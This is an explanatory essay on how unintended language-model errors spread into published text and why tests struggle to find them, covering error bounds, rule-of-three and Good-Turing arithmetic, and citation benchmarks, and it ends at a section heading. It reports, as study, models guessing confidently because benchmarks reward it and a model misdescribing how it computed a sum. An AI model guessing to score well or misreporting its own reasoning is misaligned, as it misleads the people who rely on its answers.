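# How unintended errors in text written by language models spread, and why they are hard to foresee, find and correct

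## What an unintended model error is and how it enters circulating text

A language model is a computer program that learns the patterns of written language from a large body of text and uses them to write new text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and people use them to draft reports, summarise documents, answer questions and compile references. Some of the statements they produce are model errors, meaning that they are false or unsupported although nobody intended to deceive anyone. If the user keeps the draft, an error in it can end up in a published document, where it is treated as fact by people and other models.

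In an invented example, a consultant asks a model to draft a report on rural health care for a charity, and the draft contains the sentence "Some 38 percent of the province's rural clinics lack a reliable electricity supply." The health ministry's survey puts the share at 21 percent, and no source gives 38.

In the first stage, *generation*, the model writes that sentence. In the second, *acceptance*, the consultant reads the draft, finds the figure plausible and leaves it in. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, an entry in a software-security foundation's list of risks, calls this kind of trust overreliance, meaning that users build a false output into their decisions without checking it. In the third stage, *publication*, the charity puts the report on its website under its own name, and readers may have no sign that a model drafted it.

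In the next stage, *reuse*, a newspaper takes the figure from the charity, a grant application takes it from the newspaper, and a student's thesis cites both. IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) notes in its entry on hallucination that false outputs go into downstream documents and spread from there. A careful reader who finds the figure in four places may count four sources, though all four derive from one draft. This problem is called source dependence. *The Human Guarantee* (2026), an open letter from early-career geoscientists, cautions that "citation does not constitute replication".

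The last stage is *return*, when the error reaches another model. Many AI systems include retrieval, a step in which the system fetches documents for the model to read before it answers. When someone asks a different model about the province's clinics, the search finds the newspaper article, and the answer gives 38 percent with a link. The article can also enter the training data, the text from which developers build the next model. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes both routes for science, where papers, reviews and citations can all enter search collections and training pipelines. This loop is called recirculation, and *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) simulates it with small communities of model writers that take earlier articles as input. Recirculation is distinct from model collapse, the loss of quality or variety in models that developers train repeatedly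 on model-written data, because a false figure can recirculate without any model getting worse. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that models may keep scoring well on standard benchmarks while the body of evidence behind their answers shrinks.

Some errors skip a stage. A chatbot on a company's website publishes as it generates, with no employee in between.

### Why fluent text can be false

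Developers train a model in two main phases, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, when its output is wrong. For text, the basic task is to predict the next word or fragment of a word. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with feedback that rewards some answers and penalises others. To write, the trained model calculates how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

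No step in that procedure checks the sentence against the actual clinics. The pattern "some N percent of X lack Y" is very common in the training data, so the model reproduces its grammar and authoritative tone almost perfectly. But no pattern determines the number, which may have appeared in one document or in none, and 38 fits the sentence as well as 21 does.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three dates, all wrong. They attribute such errors partly to grading. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so training a model to score well also trains it to guess. They also argue mathematically that errors would arise even if the training data contained none.

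Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) found a circuit inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that is on by default and leads the model to decline questions. Familiar names activate a second signal that switches this circuit off. When the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person, the second signal can misfire, and the model then gives a plausible but untrue answer. The paper also found that the model chooses a rhyme before it writes the line leading up to it, so "autocomplete" is too simple a description of how it writes.

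Retrieval helps because the model can take the 21 percent from the ministry's survey if the search finds it. But the search may find the newspaper instead, and a model can also misread a good document. The *International AI Safety Report* judged in February 2026 that hallucinations had generally become less likely over the previous year, but that no combination of methods was yet reliable enough for critical fields.

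### Kinds of error

Whether a statement counts as an error depends on what it is checked against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street but, when asked where he lives, answers that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher testing summaries would mark this wrong because it contradicts the source, while one testing general knowledge would mark it right. Liu and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify, before counting errors, the reference (a document, a database, the world at large), the part of it that the model can see, and a rule for which source prevails when two conflict. Under their definition, an output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to that reference and rule.

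*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, divides errors into only two classes, those that conflict with knowledge of the world and those that conflict with the text the model received. Tracing errors through documents requires a finer division, because each kind of error needs a different check.

| Kind of error | The clinic report, with this error | What a checker must do to notice |
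|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | It gives 38 percent, a figure from no source | Find a source with the true figure |
| Fabricated reference | It credits the 38 percent to a journal article that nobody wrote | Search for the article |
| Miscitation | It credits the 38 percent to the ministry's real survey, which gives 21 | Open the survey and read the right page |
| Distorted summary | It describes a rise since the last survey, where the ministry reports a fall | Compare the summary with the source, claim by claim |
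| Omission | It gives the 21 percent but drops the warning that a third of clinics never replied | Read the whole source, since every sentence in the draft matches it |
| Outdated claim | It gives the figure from a survey ten years old as the current one | Know that a newer survey exists |

The University of the Basque Country's guidance page *AI hallucinations* lists common hallucinations in academic work, including non-existent references, often with made-up identifiers, and percentages without any source.

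Omission fits badly into most definitions. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, a summary that leaves out the decisive caveat but contains nothing false has no hallucination. *HAD* (2025), which presents models for detecting hallucinations, gives omission its own category. An omission counts as a model error when the remaining sentences overstate what the source supports, as in the clinic report, which presents a partial survey as a complete one.

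*Hallucinating with AI* (2025) collects criticisms of the word "hallucination": a hallucination is a false perception, but a language model perceives nothing, and the term implies that a program has a human mind. Some prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk without concern for truth, though that term also tends to imply a mind. "Hallucination" remains the common term, and in its narrower sense it means a plausible error with no basis in the sources or the facts. This excludes outdated claims, which once had a basis. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the word more broadly, to include outdated information.

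### Intent and responsibility

Researchers who study false information usually sort it by intent. Claire Wardle, who developed the best-known scheme with Hossein Derakhshan, explains in *The Age of Information Disorder* that people who spread disinformation hope to do harm, while people who share misinformation do not realise it is false. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2022), an American think tank, lists honest mistakes, outdated statistics and data errors under misinformation. The label depends on the state of mind of the person sharing the item, so it can change as the item spreads. One person can create a piece as disinformation and another can share it in good faith, as the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe (2019) notes in its summary of Wardle's work.

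Under this scheme, the clinic figure is misinformation once the charity publishes it. Its status is unclear when the model generates it, because no person has said anything yet. OWASP's entry avoids this problem by calling any false but credible model output misinformation, regardless of intent.

In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025), a communication researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, builds an argument on that gap. Shao defines misinformation as anything that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever the cause, and disinformation as the deliberate kind. Researchers explain human misinformation by bias, motivated reasoning or the wish to deceive. Shao argues that these explanations do not apply to a model, because it has no beliefs and no aim in communicating. Shao also doubts that remedies such as fact-checking and reminders to think about accuracy are sufficient,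 because they often rest on the assumption that the communicator has intentions. Hallucinations are therefore, in Shao's view, "a distinct form of misinformation" and need a framework of their own.

The framework borrows the Swiss cheese picture of accidents, in which every safeguard has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. Shao names three slices:

- Training data contain biases, gaps and contradictions. Retrieval brings in bad documents of its own, as when Google's AI Overview presented an April Fool's joke about bees powering computers as fact.
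- The training process is opaque, so it is hard to trace an output back to its cause.
- Gatekeeping, the checking of outputs, struggles with subtle errors because of cost, volume and ambiguity.

For research on the supply of errors, Shao divides the first slice into questions on which nobody has reliable knowledge and questions on which that knowledge exists but the model has no access to it. The clinic figure belongs to the second group. For research on demand, Shao proposes studying institutions, groups and individual users, and calls the idea that fluent errors are especially persuasive "speculative".

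Shao's commentary is a proposal for research, and parts of its argument are flawed. It first calls hallucination a form of misinformation and later calls it different from misinformation, which its own broad definition rules out. It also ties the persistence of hallucinations to next-word prediction, whereas Kalai and colleagues' argument does not depend on that mechanism. The lack of intent to deceive does not distinguish models from people either, since a clerk who miscopies a number does not mean to deceive. Belief is a better basis for the distinction, because the clerk believes the number and can usually say where it came from. A model's account of its own output may just be more plausible text. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, but the computation they observed inside the model was quite different.

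An obvious objection to this is that although a model may intend nothing, the charity chose to publish, and whoever publishes a sentence answers for it. The law has mostly taken this view. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of regulation in many countries, reports that the usual response to the misuse of AI tools that hallucinate has been a fine, a warning or a report to the body that disciplines lawyers. Air Canada lost a case over a false answer from its chatbot, although no employee had approved it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), writing as engineers in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, likewise argue that an AI agent is neither a moral subject nor "the accountable control itself".

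The objection establishes who is responsible for the error. Shao accepts part of it, since users help produce hallucinations when they write vague or conflicting prompts, which make hallucinations more likely. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) describes a large middle ground of negligent, low-effort work that falls short of fraud, which includes a consultant who never looked up the clinic figure. But a responsible publisher still has to find the error. Someone hunting for disinformation can look for a motive, a campaign or a beneficiary, but there is none behind the 38 percent figure.

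### Known and unknown failure modes

Engineers call a recurring error a failure mode once they can describe it well enough to test for it. One known failure mode is that the model cites articles that do not exist, which engineers can test for by looking up every reference. Pan and colleagues recommend a table that lists each failure mode with its causes, the signals that reveal it and the controls against it. In *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, Vinay (2025) lists fifteen for systems built on language models, including changes in behaviour between versions and slow drift in long chains of reasoning. Vinay also found that existing benchmarks reveal little about stability or drift.

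An unknown failure mode is one that nobody has described, so no check is designed to catch it. For example, a model might copy figures from the wrong row whenever a table runs over a page break. Until someone notices the pattern, a reviewer who looks up every reference will still approve every affected report. Some failures arise only from a combination of components. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the model presents it as current and a technician accepts it, although no single component appears to have failed. The *International AI Safety Report* says that even developers often cannot anticipate specific failure modes or show that they will not occur, and that some, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use.

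The method of a study therefore limits which errors it can find, and most methods would miss the clinic figure. Theorists can prove that models of a certain kind must err at some minimum rate, but they cannot prove that the sentence about clinics will be one of the errors. Researchers who ask a model questions with known answers get exact error rates for those questions, but few would think to ask about one province's clinics. An audit, a systematic check of a defined body of text, measures errors in what people publish. But auditors who check only whether references exist will miss an error in a sentence that has no reference, and they often cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote the sentence.

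Case histories follow one error from document to document and can show how each safeguard failed, but they cover only errors that somebody noticed. Pan and colleagues add that incident reports can identify causes but not error rates unless total use is also counted. In experiments on reuse, researchers supply a false statement and watch what later models do with it. This isolates how errors return to models, but in a setting much smaller and tidier than the web. Studies of human and automated checkers compare the checkers' verdicts with a list of errors the researchers already know about, so they don't measure whether checkers miss other errors. Records of corrections and retractions show how long a known error stood and who kept citing it, but they leave out figures that nobody has questioned.

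## Theories of why models err and why tests cannot list every failure

Some theorists have calculated how often a language model must err under stated assumptions, without testing any model. In the best-known argument, from September 2025, Kalai and colleagues prove that writing only valid statements is in a certain sense harder than telling valid statements from errors. A base model, which is a model that has been pre-trained but not yet refined, will therefore write some errors where its training data give no basis for telling the two apart.

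### From judging statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues start with a set of plausible statements, some valid and the rest errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. They then imagine an exam called Is-It-Valid. Half of the exam statements come from the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. To answer, an examiner looks up the probability that the model gives each statement and marks it "valid" if that probability is above a threshold. Their result is

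err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

where:

- err is the probability that a statement written by the base model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of exam statements that this procedure puts in the wrong class.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and errors in the set. The threshold is 1/|E|.
- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all statements above the threshold and the total probability that those statements have in the training text.

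The proof treats the two kinds of exam mistake separately. An error that passes as valid has a probability above the threshold of 1/|E| in the model but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the exam, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. For valid statements that fail, the proof compares the total probability below the threshold, which is the same in the model and the training text, give or take δ. In the training text, all of that probability belongs to valid statements. In the model, valid statements account for at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Errors account for the rest.

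A second version of the bound covers answers to questions. It includes a ratio, the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. A question about a birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is about 0.005. If the exam procedure misclassifies 10 percent of birthday claims and δ is close to zero, at least 19 percent of the model's answers are wrong.

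δ should be small after pre-training. The training procedure penalises a model for giving low probability to real text, and if δ were large, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would reduce the penalty. Kalai and colleagues also reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, in which the pre-trained model is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the model after reinforcement learning is less so.

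### Facts that appear once

The bound is useful only if something is known about err_iiv. Kalai and colleagues work this out for arbitrary facts, meaning facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays or the share of one province's clinics without reliable electricity. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training data, while another person's may appear only in an obituary. They call a question a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once, and define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

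err ≥ sr − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If 20 percent of the birthday statements in the data concern people whose birthday appears only once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The third term is a margin for chance. It takes almost 12 percentage points off the bound when N is a million, and 1.5 points when N is 100 million. The bound is also nearly tight, because a calibrated model with an error rate close to the singleton rate exists.

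Rare facts are only one source of error. Some models are too simple for the task. For example, a model that predicts each word from the previous two cannot reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" at the end of a sentence that began with "she" or "he", so it must be wrong half the time on such a pair. Some problems, such as decrypting a message without the key, take too much computation to solve. Real training text also contains falsehoods, which models can repeat. Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training data, which makes their result stronger because they expect error rates to be higher when the data contains errors.

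### Abstaining, and why models guess

The bound does not make errors inevitable, since a model can abstain when it is uncertain, as Kalai and colleagues stress. They describe a system that never errs because it answers only from a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know".

The bound does not constrain such a system because its δ is large. Suppose that birthday questions in the training text are followed by an answer 95 percent of the time and by "I don't know" 5 percent of the time, and that a model always replies "I don't know". The model gives that reply a probability of 100 percent instead of 5 percent, so δ is 0.95 and the bound falls below zero. Such a model fits the training text poorly, so pre-training tends not to produce it, and developers would have to create it in post-training.

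The usual tests discourage models from saying "I don't know", since that answer earns no points and a guess might. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale may still rank "I don't know" below an answer that contains errors.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that each question state a confidence target, t, and that a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right then gains p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average by answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge that cites this argument, deducts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a target of 0.5. Its publisher, Artificial Analysis, also reports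 wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. A model that answers few questions correctly can therefore do well on that measure if it declines to answer most of the others.

The arithmetic in the argument about incentives is sound. But a review of ten benchmarks does not show how much of the error rate incentives explain, because it does not measure how far errors would fall if developers trained the same model under different grading.

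When a model abstains from answers it is unsure of, it also withholds correct ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, distinguish calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and reports 60 percent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25 percent. To reduce the rate to 5 percent by withholding the least confident answers, it had to discard 52 percent of its correct answers.

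In that simulation, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 71 percent of the time. Published methods mostly score between 70 and 85 percent on this measure for realistic factual questions. Even at 85 percent, the model would lose about 28 percent of its correct answers, and the loss falls below 5 percent only at a score of 95 percent or more. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found three existing models that declined about half of its questions.

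Yona and colleagues would rather have models answer and state their uncertainty. They count only confident errors as hallucinations, and treat a wrong answer with a suitable warning as a hypothesis for the reader to check. The warning helps the person who reads the model's answer, but it helps later readers less, since a consultant can shorten "possibly around 38 percent" to "38 percent" before the charity publishes the report.

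### Replies and extensions in 2026

In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) argue that a model's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because its memory is limited. They treat a model as a store of facts that scores every plausible statement by how likely it is to be one of those facts. Their assumptions favor the model, since the data are perfect, the number of facts is finite, and the model may reject any statement it has not stored. They prove that the memory needed per fact depends on how different the scores of facts and non-facts have to be.

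By their formula, a model that accepts every stored fact and wrongly accepts a share ε of false statements needs log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. That is about 6.6 bits if it accepts 1 percent of false statements and about 10 if it accepts 0.1 percent. Each halving of the share takes one more bit, and in the limiting case they study, where facts are extremely rare among plausible statements, no finite memory brings it to zero. Under the standard training penalty, the best use of limited memory is to give all facts high confidence and some false statements exactly the same confidence, so abstaining when confidence is low cannot catch those errors. In their experiments, small models trained on random strings behaved this way, as did larger ones fine-tuned on real book numbers. The theory also explains why retrieval helps with such facts, since the documents serve as extra memory.

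Others went back to the version of the theorem that Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, which had no prompts and no option to abstain. With enough training data, one form of that bound no longer ruled out a hallucination rate of zero, so more data might have solved the problem. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, removed the dependence on the amount of data. They define innovation as the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. If true statements are rare, and nothing in the data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another, a new statement is almost certainly false. Neither more data nor giving up calibration can then eliminate hallucination as long as the model keeps innovating.

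Much depends on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That assumption suits arbitrary facts such as birthdays, but a model can also work out that 2.3 is less than 8.7 without having seen that comparison. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under this assumption a model could discover almost nothing. They add a frontier of candidate statements, each with a probability of being true between α and β. The ratio of correct discoveries to hallucinations on the frontier lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the model should produce one hallucination for each discovery.

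The researchers tested a related prediction by training models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. Models whose training data contained more facts that appeared only once made more correct discoveries. So the rare facts that theorists blame for hallucinations also seem to help models make useful guesses, at least in those two fields.

Models also make errors that have little to do with rare facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) took pairs of similar scientists, wrote a paragraph that fitted both, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models which scientist the text described. Error rates ran from 2.5 to 37 percent across eight set-ups. In many cases, the model failed to use relevant facts that it had answered correctly when asked about them separately.

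Hu and colleagues argue that models can err when a very common association overrides the detail that matters. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, because short distances usually go with walking, even though the car has to be there. The researchers' mathematical account makes the strong assumption that the prompt does little to shift the model between the two candidate answers. Their experiments show the behaviour but not the mechanism inside the model. Kalai and colleagues' general bound still applies to such errors because it covers any kind of misclassification, but the singleton rate, which is based on a count of rare facts in the training data, does not predict them.

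### What a clean test can rule out

Listing the errors that a particular model makes requires examining a sample of its outputs, which may not include every error the model can make.

If a tester checks n independent outputs for a certain failure that occurs at rate p, the probability of finding no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95 percent standard, the highest failure rate compatible with a clean test is the one that makes this probability 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n.

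Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients. The standard formula for a confidence interval does not work when the number of events is zero, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback explain in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*.

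If a test of 3,000 outputs finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. At that rate, ten million outputs would contain about 10,000 errors. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot establish that. A model that fails once in a thousand outputs would pass such a test about one time in twenty. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million outputs without a failure.

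### A good estimate of the rate, a poor list of the kinds

Most tests find errors, but they cannot list every kind. For example, a hypothetical model makes 1,000 kinds of error, each once in 100,000 outputs. If no output contains more than one error, the total error rate is 1,000/100,000, or 1 percent.

A test of 3,000 outputs finds about 30 errors. That number will vary by chance but usually stay between 19 and 41, so the tester's estimate of the total error rate will usually fall between roughly 0.6 and 1.4 percent, which is fairly good for a modest test.

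The test is much worse at listing the kinds of error. Each kind has about a 3 percent chance of appearing at least once in the test (1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^3,000). The tester therefore sees about 30 of the 1,000 kinds, nearly all of them once, and misses the other 970. If developers fixed every kind on the list, the error rate would fall from 1 percent to 0.97 percent, and ten million outputs would still contain about 97,000 errors.

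| Outputs tested | Errors found, on average | Kinds seen, out of 1,000 | Chance that the next output has an error of an unseen kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 30 | 30 | 0.97% |
| 30,000 | 300 | 259 | 0.74% |
| 300,000 | 3,000 | 950 | 0.05% |

A real tester does not know that there are 1,000 kinds, but can still estimate the last column from the test results alone. The method goes back to the wartime code-breakers at Bletchley Park. I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing (*Besting Good–Turing*, 2025). The Good-Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of outputs. In the example, about 29 kinds appear exactly once on average, and 29/3,000 is 0.97 percent.

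The estimate works because the "next" output can be treated as one picked at random from a set of 3,001. Its error is of a new kind exactly when that kind appears only once in the set. So the chance of a new kind is the expected number of kinds that appear once, divided by 3,001. *Forking* (2026) gives this as an exact identity. Using the 3,000 outputs that the tester has instead makes almost no difference.

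The singleton rate in Kalai and colleagues' theorem is the same estimate, applied to training data to measure how many facts the model has never seen instead of how many errors the tester has never seen. In simulations with 100 equally likely items, *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that the estimate followed the true unseen probability closely and varied less as the sample grew. The estimate can be unreliable in less favourable cases, and *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) proposes a correction that uses extra information about the items already seen.

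But the estimate gives a probability and does not show how many kinds of error exist. If the model had 100,000 kinds of error instead, each occurring once in ten million outputs, the total rate would still be 1 percent and the test would again find about 30 errors, almost always of different kinds. The tester could seldom tell the two models apart, although one has a hundred times as many kinds of error as the other. The estimate also does not show what the unseen errors are like, including whether they are trivial or dangerous. A deliberate or automated search may find rare errors faster than random sampling, but it does not show how often they occur in ordinary use.

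*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) notes that few researchers have linked the estimation of unseen events to the risks of deploying a machine-learning system. The paper extends the estimate to include situations that the data cover too thinly, as well as those missing from the data, so that engineers can decide where the system should abstain.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

All of these calculations assume that graders recognise every error. If graders notice only half of the failures of some kind, a test of 3,000 outputs with no recorded failures limits the rate of that kind to 0.2 percent instead of 0.1. If they notice none, the test sets no limit on that rate, and the Good-Turing estimate also misses these failures because the graders recorded the outputs as correct. Kalai and colleagues warn that language models, which grade several of the benchmarks they reviewed, may sometimes accept a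 confident wrong answer.

*MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) checked what 29 models wrote about Monperrus's own life, a subject on which Monperrus could recognise nearly any falsehood. The best model graders scored 0.93 out of 1 at identifying hallucinations Monperrus had already found, on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. That is a good result for known errors, but few testers know their subject as well as their own biography. Someone who grades the clinic report without the ministry's survey has no reason to mark 38 percent as wrong.

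The calculations also assume that the tested outputs are a random sample of what the model will write in use. Kalai and colleagues list a shift between training and use among the causes of error. Their example is asking which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead, a wording that may be rare in the training data and that some models get wrong. The same kind of shift can occur between a test and use. If a model misreads figures only when a table runs over a page break, and the test documents contain no such tables, even three million error-free outputs will not reveal that failure. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) complains that the performance tests AI companies use do not measure what matters in a newsroom. Repetition within a test causes a related problem. Asking 100 questions about each of 30 documents yields 3,000 outputs, but they are not independent, so the rule of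 three gives too low an upper limit on the error rate.

Finally, a test result applies only to the version of the model that produced the outputs. A new version may lose old errors and gain new ones, so the tester cannot count the 3,000 clean outputs toward it without some reason to think that both versions fail in the same way. A system with retrieval can change even when its model does not, because the documents it searches keep changing. Grading one version may also take longer than the developer takes to release the next, since a tester who wants to limit a failure to one in a million outputs needs three million graded outputs from each version.

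## Tests of how models fail and searches for unknown failures

Testers can count errors only if they know the right answers. References are convenient to test because publishers' databases record each article's authors, title, year and journal, so a program can check thousands of model-written references without human review.

### References written from memory

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models from six developers on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models had no access to search. The main prompt told them to cite only papers they were confident existed but also to list at least eight, which pushes a model to guess when fewer than eight papers meet that condition.

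The models produced 69,557 references. A program searched three databases for each one and scored the best match out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Naser counted the 42 percent of references that scored below 80 as hallucinated.

Most of these were probably references to real papers with some details wrong. About 58 percent of them scored between 65 and 79. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references in that range, and it found 71 of the papers. Moving the cut-off to 65 lowers the share of all references that fall below it from 42 to 17 percent. Only 2.5 percent of all references scored below 30, meaning that they resembled nothing in the databases. The rate of fabricated references is therefore between 2.5 and about 17 percent, depending on whether a reference whose title partly matches a real one is counted as garbled or invented.

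| Model | References produced | Scored below 80 | Scored below 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
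| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The cut-off also changes the ranking. GPT-5 nano drops from second to fifth under the looser rule, and Kimi K2.5 drops from sixth to last. Under both rules, GPT-5 mini did better than the older GPT-4o mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5, so a newer model is not always safer. The two GPT-5 models also wrote far fewer references than the others. Naser suggests that their developer may have trained them to cite only when confident, which would be a form of abstaining.

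Under the stricter rule, the rate was 27 percent in AI, 39 percent in biomedicine, 42 percent in climate science and 50 percent in structural engineering. Naser's explanation is that AI papers are mostly free online and so are common in training data, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals. The rate was 74 percent when the prompt asked for recent advances and 55 percent when it asked for the most influential papers, and all ten models did worse on the recent ones.

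Both of those rates are higher than the overall 42 percent, so the overall figure must include easier prompts. In one part of the study, the models only had to pick papers from a list of candidates, and those answers probably lower the average. A user who asks one of these models for references from scratch should expect worse results than the table suggests.

Naser also found no fabricated references in 3,030 answers to prompts that told the models not to cite anything. Naser concludes from this that models fabricate references only when asked for them, but the result mainly shows that the models followed the instruction.

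Naser left out the largest models, and earlier studies covered models that are now obsolete. Naser recounts that in 2023 Walters and Wilder checked 636 references by hand and found that 55 percent of those from GPT-3.5 and 18 percent of those from GPT-4 were fabricated. In 2024, Chelli and colleagues studied medical references and found that only 16 to 20 percent of the DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers assign to articles, were correct. Each study defined an error differently, so these figures and Naser's do not show a trend.

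### References written with search

In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which could search the web. They gave each model the titles and first authors of 931 real papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, and asked for a complete entry for each in BibTeX, a standard format for bibliographic records. Because the papers were real, the test measured how often models get the details of a real paper wrong, rather than how often they invent one.

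The models got 83.6 percent of the details right, but only 50.9 percent of the entries were right in every detail. Each entry had about eight details. If errors had been spread evenly and independently, only about 24 percent of entries would have been fully correct (0.836⁸ ≈ 0.24), so the errors must be concentrated in certain entries.

Rao and Callison-Burch found that some entries had a single wrong detail, such as a page number, and a reader could still find the paper. In other entries, the authors, title and journal were all wrong, as if the model had substituted a different work. If that work exists, a checker who only confirms that the cited paper is real will approve the entry.

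Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. Rao and Callison-Burch take this as a sign that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. In their data, search also seems to be part of the problem. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7 percent for those published in 2025 to 34.6 percent for those published in 2026, even though its training data ended before either group appeared. They attribute the drop to search engines not having indexed the newest papers yet.

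Neither study ran the same model on the same task with and without search, so comparing them does not show how much search helps. The comparison does show that models with search still make many errors, and that these errors are harder to spot than citations of papers that do not exist.

### Averages that hide unreliable answers

An average error rate does not show whether a model fails on the same questions each time. For example, two models could each average 97 percent on the same 100 questions. The first always fails the same three questions, while the second has a 3 percent chance of failing any question on any attempt. If a tester asks every question four times, the first model answers 97 questions correctly all four times, and the second only about 89 (0.97⁴ is 0.885). One round of testing finds all of the first model's failures, but the second model fails on different questions in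 each round.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of reliability in 18 models. Its benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a photographed neon sign. To pass a family, a model must answer all four variants correctly across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

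The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure they averaged 86 percent, with scores from 80.5 to 92.4. They passed every family when they had several attempts and needed only one success, so their failures were mostly lapses on tasks they could do. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ran from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

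One correct answer thus shows that a model can answer a question, but not that it will do so next time or when the wording changes. Rojas points out that a model with these single-try scores can still fail most tasks that have many steps. If each step has a 97 percent chance of being right, the chance of getting every step right falls below half at 23 steps. The same calculation applies to a report with 23 figures if their errors are independent.

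Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, so the scores are not everyday error rates. More than half of the questions include an image, and errors in visual perception account for 73 percent of the wrong answers. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that averages can mislead than of how often models make errors in prose.

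### How ProbeLLM searches for weaknesses

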